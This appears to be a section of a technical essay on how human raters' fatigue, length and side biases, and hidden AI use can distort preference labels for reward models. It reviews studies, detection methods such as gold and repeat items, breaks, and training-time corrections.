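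In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people had to move a mouse over blurred text to read it. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, mostly near the end. Pairs of raters who agreed had read about as much as pairs who disagreed. Still, if everyone skips the end of an answer, they can all miss the same mistake there and agree.

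Each person judged only ten pairs, so skipping doesn't require a long session. Raters may skip more when they're tired, but they could also prefer short answers because those take less effort to read. Any length bias caused by fatigue could therefore favor either long or short answers.

The evidence that raters habitually favour one position is weaker. *A simple satisficing model* reports a survey in which people tended to choose options further to the left, especially when there were many options. De Langis and colleagues used only two answers, randomised their sides, and found no significant preference for either side. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They couldn't tell whether this was a habit or whether stronger models had written more of the second answers. None of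 these results distinguishes tired people from rested ones.

A habit of favoring one side is also easier to make harmless than a habit of judging by length. If software shuffles which side each answer appears on, the side habit acts like random error. Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of length, because length is part of the answer.

A tired rater could also press the tie button. If the true score difference is 1 and raters record a tie on a random 30% of comparisons, the reward model learns a difference of 0.67, the same as if 15% of the labels had been flipped. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reports simulations in which a "no preference" option also made measured differences too small. Extra ties therefore make real preferences look weaker but don't favour either answer, unless raters use them more for one kind of content.

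The studies of tie buttons don't show that tired people press them more often. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that judges differ in how large a difference must be before they stop calling it a tie. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) included a "not sure" button because earlier work had found that having one reduced stress and fatigue. Wang and colleagues left out the tie option to make raters look harder for differences. This may work with attentive raters, but a tired one who can't record a tie might pick the longer answer, which would replace a harmless tie with a biased label.

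Research on other repeated decisions gives mixed support for the idea that tired people rely on shortcuts. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 financial forecasts, in which analysts relied more on rules of thumb after issuing many forecasts in a day. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested whether tired nurses on a Swedish medical helpline fell back on their most common urgency rating or gave higher ratings overall. They compared nurses on overlapping morning and afternoon shifts, and calls before and after breaks. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under the hypothesis that fatigue had no effect as under the hypothesis that it had the predicted effect.

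The helpline study is the stronger evidence, because the team fixed its hypotheses and tests in advance. But raters may be more willing than nurses to take shortcuts, because a nurse who misjudges a call may endanger a patient, while a rater will probably never hear about a misjudged pair.

Surveys that ask people to make a series of choices are closer to preference labelling, though much shorter. In *Balancing the rota*, nurses made 12 choices between shift patterns and became more averse to losing whole weekends as they went on, which could reflect fatigue or clearer preferences. *How Much Credence Does It Take?* cites an analysis that found no fatigue effects in five datasets from such surveys.

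### How the order of work directs the error

If tired raters lean in one direction, the order of their work determines which labels the lean affects. Suppose a rater judges 400 pairs from version 1 of a policy and 400 from version 2. One answer in each pair is longer, but a careful rater would have no preference. The rater chooses the longer answer in 50% of the first 400 comparisons and, when tired, in 60% of the last 400.

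| Order of work | Longer answer chosen, version 1 | Longer answer chosen, version 2 | Score advantage for length, versions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, then version 2 | 50% | 60% | 0 and 0.41 |
| Shuffled | 55% | 55% | 0.20 and 0.20 |

The rater chooses the longer answer 440 times in 800 under both orders, so shuffling doesn't reduce the total error, but it spreads the error across both versions instead of leaving it all on version 2. At a penalty of 0.2, training would multiply the odds of a longer answer from version 2 by about 7.6 under the fixed order and 2.7 under the shuffled one. These figures assume that the reward model can distinguish the two versions' answers. If the answers are very similar, it will learn something close to the average of 0.20 under either order.

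The fixed order also makes the cause unclear, because version 2's longer answers might really be better. With shuffled pairs, the preference for longer answers rises from 50% early in the session to 60% late for both versions, so the change of version can't explain the rise.

The same problem arises if a queue is sorted by topic. If raters always reach medical questions last, the reward model may learn to favour longer answers only for medical questions. An analyst who then controls for topic, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend, would also remove the effect of tiredness, so the hypothesis would look weaker even if it were true.

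A fixed order can also undo the benefit of having several people judge each pair. If three raters work through the same list and all tire halfway, every pair in the second half gets all three labels from tired raters. If each rater gets a separate random order, only about one pair in eight does.

The order of cases can also produce a pattern that looks like fatigue but isn't. Andersson and colleagues describe a well-known study in which judges granted parole more often in the morning and after food breaks, which its researchers attributed to fatigue. Critics have argued that the effect was probably overestimated. When cases are scheduled in advance, the late ones may differ from the early ones. Andersson and colleagues avoided comparing times of day because the mix of patients changes from hour to hour.

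Steady average performance is more informative when tasks are shuffled. In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (2021), 37 people followed written directions, some of which the researchers had deliberately altered. Their average performance didn't drift over time, which the researchers attributed partly to shuffling the order of the tasks. Random order can't stop people from tiring or learning, but it makes it unlikely that a change in difficulty hid a change in the raters.

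A project that trains on live labels can't shuffle its versions completely, because version 2 doesn't exist yet when raters judge version 1. It can still stagger the raters' slots so that some of them are fresh whenever clips from a new version arrive.

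## Ways to detect and limit fatigue

The most common check on raters is the gold item, whose answer the team already knows. To look for a within-session decline, the team spreads gold items evenly through each sitting and compares accuracy in the two halves. If accuracy is $p_1$ in the early half and $p_2$ in the late half, the number of gold items needed in each half is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

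The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 90% accuracy from 85%, a team needs about 680 gold items in each half.

Few projects could collect 1,360 gold items from one person. Bragg, Mausam and Weld write in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* that employers typically make 10% to 30% of a worker's tasks gold, a flat rate they call arbitrary and wasteful. At 10%, someone who compares clips every four seconds for two hours sees 90 gold items in each half of the sitting. The team would need eight such sittings to detect the five-point fall. With one sitting, it could reliably detect only a fall to about 74%. If each comparison takes 10 minutes, the gold items alone would take 227 hours.

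Teams therefore have to pool results across raters. If 50 people each rate 14 gold items in each half of a sitting, the team gets 700 gold ratings per half, though it needs more if some people decline much faster than others. Pooled results show whether raters get worse on average, but they can't identify the few who get much worse.

The difficulty of the gold items also matters. In the drift-diffusion example, tiredness lowers accuracy much more on hard pairs than on easy ones, so detecting it takes about 105 hard gold items in each half, compared with roughly 450 easy items. But hard comparisons seldom have an agreed answer, so a team that keeps only the pairs its experts agree on will mostly keep easy ones.

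Gold items can also expose a shared shortcut if the longer answer is better in half of them and worse in the other half. A rater who is right on 95% of the pairs where the longer answer is better, but only 75% of the others, is probably favouring length. Their overall accuracy of 85% would not distinguish this bias from random mistakes.

Raters usually don't know which items are gold, and those who work it out can save their effort for those items. But telling raters which items are gold can help. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* describes a task in which people drew boxes around objects in images and became less accurate as the images needed more effort. The researchers tried several standard quality methods, and only visible gold items with regular feedback improved the work. The feedback may have taught people the task or reminded them that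 somebody was checking, but it wouldn't make a rater less tired.

### Checks without known answers

A repeat item is a comparison that the same rater sees again. *Where crowdsourced data quietly fails*, a guide from the makers of the labelling tool Label Studio, recommends using repeat items alongside gold items because dashboards that track speed and completion don't show the common failures.

A team can compare the two halves of a sitting by repeating some pairs within the early half and others within the late half, swapping the sides on each repeat. If the flip rate rises from 10% to 15%, self-agreement falls from 82% to 74.5%. Detecting that drop takes about 470 repeats in each half, fewer than the 680 gold items needed to detect the same rise in flip rate.

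The calculation assumes that a rater's errors on the two showings of a pair are independent. Someone who remembers the pair will give the same answer however tired they are, and long written answers are probably easier to remember than clips of a walking robot. Repeating a pair with the sides swapped also exposes a rater who always picks the left side, but not one who always picks the longer answer, because that rater makes the same choice both times.

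Checking for runs of identical answers takes almost no effort. If software randomly places the two clips on the left and right, a careful rater should pick left about half the time. In an hour of 900 comparisons, chance alone produces about one run of ten or more identical answers, so investigating every such run would mostly waste time. A run of 20 would appear by chance only about once in 1,200 hours. But this check won't catch a rater who guesses at random or alternates between left and right, because neither produces suspicious runs.

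Response times are just as easy to record but harder to interpret, since practice speeds people up and tiredness may barely change their average time. For any check, the team has to know how far into the sitting each answer came, because an overall gold score of 85% could belong to someone who was steady throughout or to someone who fell from 90% to 80%.

### Session caps, breaks and variety

Capping session length avoids late-session labels instead of checking them. The studies of decline don't support a particular limit. A cap does little harm to a project if other raters are available, but it reduces each person's earnings. Raters who need the money may also go straight to another company's tasks and start those tired.

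Controlled trials have tested short breaks. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) gave MTurk workers at least an hour of tasks. The tasks were rating Wikipedia articles, deciding whether to merge database entries, and identifying the subjects of images. Some workers occasionally got a comic to read, some got a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds, and others got no breaks. Each combination of task and break had 30 workers, and total pay was equal across the conditions.

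The researchers measured how many tasks people did before leaving. The table converts their regression coefficients into average task counts, assuming the model has the usual logarithmic form.

| Job | No break | Game | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating articles | 5.4 | 16.0 | 24.5 |
| Merging entries | 12.7 | 16.9 (not significant) | 35.8 |
| Identifying images | 47.6 | 22.1 | 71.1 (not significant) |

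Comics kept people working much longer on the two slower jobs. The game seemed to make people quit the image job, which was the most similar to comparing clips, but this could easily be chance because the p-value was 0.042 and it was one of six comparisons.

Accuracy and speed improved slightly with breaks, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a real improvement. The result is also harder to interpret because breaks could have affected who kept working. If a comic kept tired workers from leaving, their mistakes would lower the group's accuracy even if the comic had helped each of them.

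In *And Now for Something Completely Different*, Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) followed up with what they called micro-diversions. *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, a reader's notes on the paper, reports that a diversion about every 10 minutes raised retention on article rating by 20% and did not affect accuracy. In the bachelor's thesis *Conversation Workflows with Micro-breaks in Conversational Crowdsourcing*, van der Veeken (2021) used a chat interface to offer workers breaks. Nobody took one, although workers said they generally take fewer breaks than they would like. Engagement and quality still rose slightly, which rest can't explain.

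Breaks may do more for how people feel. *'Micro-breaks' from tasks show promise in boosting well-being* describes Patricia Albulescu and colleagues' review of 22 studies, in which breaks of 10 minutes or less were generally associated with less fatigue and more vigour. The crowd-work trials, however, mainly show that breaks keep people working. This helps employers who are short of labour, but it could increase the number of labels produced at the end of a long sitting.

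A paid break also has to improve the remaining labels enough to make up for the ones lost. Ten minutes of rest in every hour reduces 900 clip comparisons to 750. If the flip rate without breaks averages 15%, the break must bring it below about 11.7% to make up for that loss, according to the information formula. None of the trials measured flip rates. An unpaid break costs the project no wages, but gives raters a reason to skip it.

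Variety might relieve boredom without stopping work. But switching also takes effort, and Rzeszotarski and colleagues suspect this is why the game did little for people merging entries. A preference project could mix topics or kinds of comparison in a random order.

### Choosing who judges what

A project could send each item to the annotator most likely to judge it well at that moment, instead of giving everyone the same schedule. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning Using a Mood and Fatigue-Aware Recommender System*, ranked the available annotators for each item by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. In tests on five datasets, including wine quality and handwritten digits, annotators made fewer errors when the ranking included mood and fatigue. The models trained on their labels also became more accurate, but the improvement was smaller.

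Mortágua simulated the annotators, set tiredness to reduce their performance by 2% or 4%, and gave the recommender their fatigue levels, so it's not surprising that using those levels reduced errors. A real project would have to ask raters how tired they are, and raters who lose work by admitting they're tired have a good reason to hide it.

Mou and colleagues use a person's recent record instead of asking. Their system assigns each item to an AI classifier or a human expert, depending partly on how often the expert has been right lately. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it did better than a version that ignored time. The experts were again simulated, and some followed the accuracy curves of real CIFAR-10H workers.

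People running preference projects rarely know whether a rater's latest answer was right. If one item in ten has a known answer (a gold item), the system gets an update about every 40 seconds from a rater comparing clips, but only every 100 minutes from one who spends 10 minutes on each pair. The system keeps a rater's last result until it next consults them, so someone who did badly before lunch could still look unreliable after a rest.

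Another approach is to give people fewer pairs to judge. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels every pair and the team trains a reward model on those labels. The software then sorts the pairs by how well the reward model's scores fit the labels, keeps the labels that fit well and reverses those that the scores strongly contradict. People judge pairs in between, where the language model is likely to have been wrong. The team then retrains the reward model and repeats the process. On HH-RLHF and a set of Reddit summaries, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% as many human labels.

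Suppose a project has 100,000 comparisons, and raters take one minute to judge an ordinary pair and two to judge a hard one. Judging every pair would take at least 1,667 hours, while judging the hardest 6.5% would take 217. The team could then keep every sitting short, but raters would no longer get easy pairs between the hard ones, and easy gold items would stand out. Xu and colleagues counted labels, so their results don't show how tiring the remaining work is.

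### AI help, allowed and hidden

Raters can also use AI while they judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) let human annotators use search engines and AI assistants, but didn't allow them to rely entirely on a language model. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a model run any code whose correctness was in question, and they made the final judgement themselves. Their labels then served as examples for AI judges, which labelled far more pairs.

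Liu and colleagues compared versions of the process and found that the human labels, the AI labelling guided by those labels and the strict protocol all improved the reward models. This supports careful use of tools, but the comparison measured the quality of the reward models, not the annotators' effort or fatigue. A tool that checks a fact for a rater saves work on a well-defined step, but one that recommends an answer could bias raters in the same direction, especially if tired raters accept its advice more readily. A team could test this by offering the tool on a random half of the pairs, both early and late in each sitting.

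Other projects ban AI altogether. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for using it. Colleagues who review their work look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. These reviewers are told to judge the overall pattern and not to use AI detectors, which contractors are told are unreliable. When a rater only clicks left or right, there is no wording to examine, so speed is one of the few remaining clues.

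One dismissed contractor told Cox that they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work, which sounds more like boredom than fatigue. Another person, who had worked for various AI companies, said they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. These anonymous accounts can't show how common either habit is, but they add to the possible reasons for fast work. The table gives the pattern expected from each reason, though nobody has tested these patterns on preference raters.

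| Reason for faster work | Accuracy on gold items | Agreement on repeat items |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Steady or rising | Steady or rising |
| Easier pairs | Steady, if the gold items are equally hard throughout | Rising |
| Hurry or skimming | Falling, most of all on long answers | Falling |
| Random choice | About 50% | About 50% |
| Deliberately picking the worse answer | Well below 50% | High |
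| Undeclared use of AI | Possibly high | Possibly high |

The behaviour in the last row is hard to detect, because a rater who pastes both answers into a good chatbot may pass every check. The project would then be paying human rates for an AI's preferences. Dismissing raters for speed alone would remove some of these people, but also the most practised honest raters.

### Correcting for errors during training

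After collecting labels, a team can still change how the reward model learns from them. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used label smoothing, which gives the chosen answer slightly less than full credit and the rejected answer the rest. If the rejected answer gets 10%, even a unanimous preference produces a score difference of at most 2.2.

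Smoothing stops the reward model from becoming too confident, but it further shrinks score differences that random flips have already made too small. In the earlier example with a 10% flip rate, smoothing by 10% would reduce a learned difference of 1.83 to 1.32.

A noise-robust loss can reverse the shrinkage. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose

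$$L = -\log\frac{\exp(\Delta)+a}{\exp(\Delta)+1}, \qquad a=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the other's, and $\eta$ is the assumed flip rate. Apart from a constant, this is the allowance for error that Christiano and colleagues made in 2017, with $\eta$ at 5%.

Wang and colleagues proved that their loss still works if the team overestimates the flip rate, but their proof assumes that each pair has one answer that every careful rater would prefer. When careful raters disagree, overestimating the rate exaggerates the majority's preference. For example, if they split 73 to 27 and the true flip rate is 10%, assuming 20% increases a score difference of 1 to 1.44.

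The team can also give less weight to labels from raters who make more errors. For close pairs, the best weight for a label is proportional to $1-2e$, where $e$ is the rater's flip rate. If one rater has a flip rate of 5% and another 20%, the second rater's labels should count two-thirds as much as the first's. With an hour's work from each, this weighting raises the value of their data from the equivalent of 1,013 perfect labels to 1,053, a gain of only 4%. The gain is much larger if the second rater is close to guessing. With a flip rate of 40%, the value of the same two hours rises from 545 perfect labels to 765. The team needs to estimate each rater's flip rate to set the weights, and an estimate from 90 gold items has a standard error of about four percentage points.

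All of these methods work best when errors are random, and they can make a shared bias worse. Suppose two answers are equally good, but tired raters pick the longer one 60% of the time. Correcting for 10% random flips raises the 60% to 62.5%, because the correction is based on the assumption that random errors weakened a stronger preference. Down-weighting doesn't help either if all the raters lean the same way.

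### Filtering and honest minorities

Some methods flag individual labels that seem wrong. Wang and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their scores. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average contradicted the human label. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 16% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest scores, compared with 96% of the 500 with the highest. Reversing the most suspect labels improved the reward model.

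The ten models learned from the same labels in different orders, so they would all pick up a bias that most raters shared, and GPT-4 may have had the same bias. The vote can find labels that go against the general pattern, but it can't show whether the pattern itself is wrong.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* compares each label with those on similar items and drops a chosen fraction that fit worst, instead of reversing them. This allows error rates to differ between items, which suits tired raters better than a single flip rate. In the same paper, separate error-detection software run on public datasets flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer and 47.8% in SHP, which comes from votes on Reddit. The SHP figure is hard to believe as an error rate and probably includes a lot of ordinary disagreement.

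The main danger of filtering by consensus is that it can remove careful raters because they disagree with the majority. If 80 careful raters like detailed answers and 20 like short ones, a filter that drops the least typical fifth could remove all 20, and the reward model would learn only the preference for detail. If most raters have started favouring length because they are tired, the filter would remove the few who are still reading carefully. Label Studio points out that majority voting has the same problem.

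It is safer to exclude labels based on how the rater was working, for example when the rater failed a set of gold items or gave contradictory answers to repeated items over an hour. Excluding these labels can still shift the results, as it did when Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters from PluriHarms. Teams should therefore keep the excluded labels and check whether the trained model changes without them.

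### Records needed to study fatigue

Most of these checks and corrections depend on records that projects could collect automatically. The following records would be enough to look for fatigue and test the main alternative explanations.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A lasting pseudonym for each rater, and a session number | Separates changes within a person from changes in who is working |
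| Position in the session, time of day and all breaks | Separates time spent working from the hour, and shows whether rest helps |
| When each pair appeared, when the rater answered, and any loading delay | Separates slow judgements from slow software |
| The pair, the side of each answer, both lengths, the topic and the policy version | Shows whether the work became harder and whether raters favour a side or length |
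| How the software chose the pair, and whether it was a gold or repeat item | Prevents a queue of harder pairs from looking like a decline |
| The original choice, including ties, skips and expired tasks | Preserves evidence that later filtering would remove |
| The pay rule, task timer, slot length and reason for stopping | Helps to separate fatigue from hurry and shows who left early |
| AI tools that the rater could use, and any use they declared | Helps to explain sudden changes in speed or style |
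| The version of the instructions | Separates a change in the rater from a change in the task |

Raters may also have worked elsewhere that day, which only they can report. They are more likely to answer honestly if they can't lose work for it, so the team should keep these reports away from the people who decide whom to dismiss. The records will be much more informative if the team also shuffles the pairs and assigns session lengths at random.
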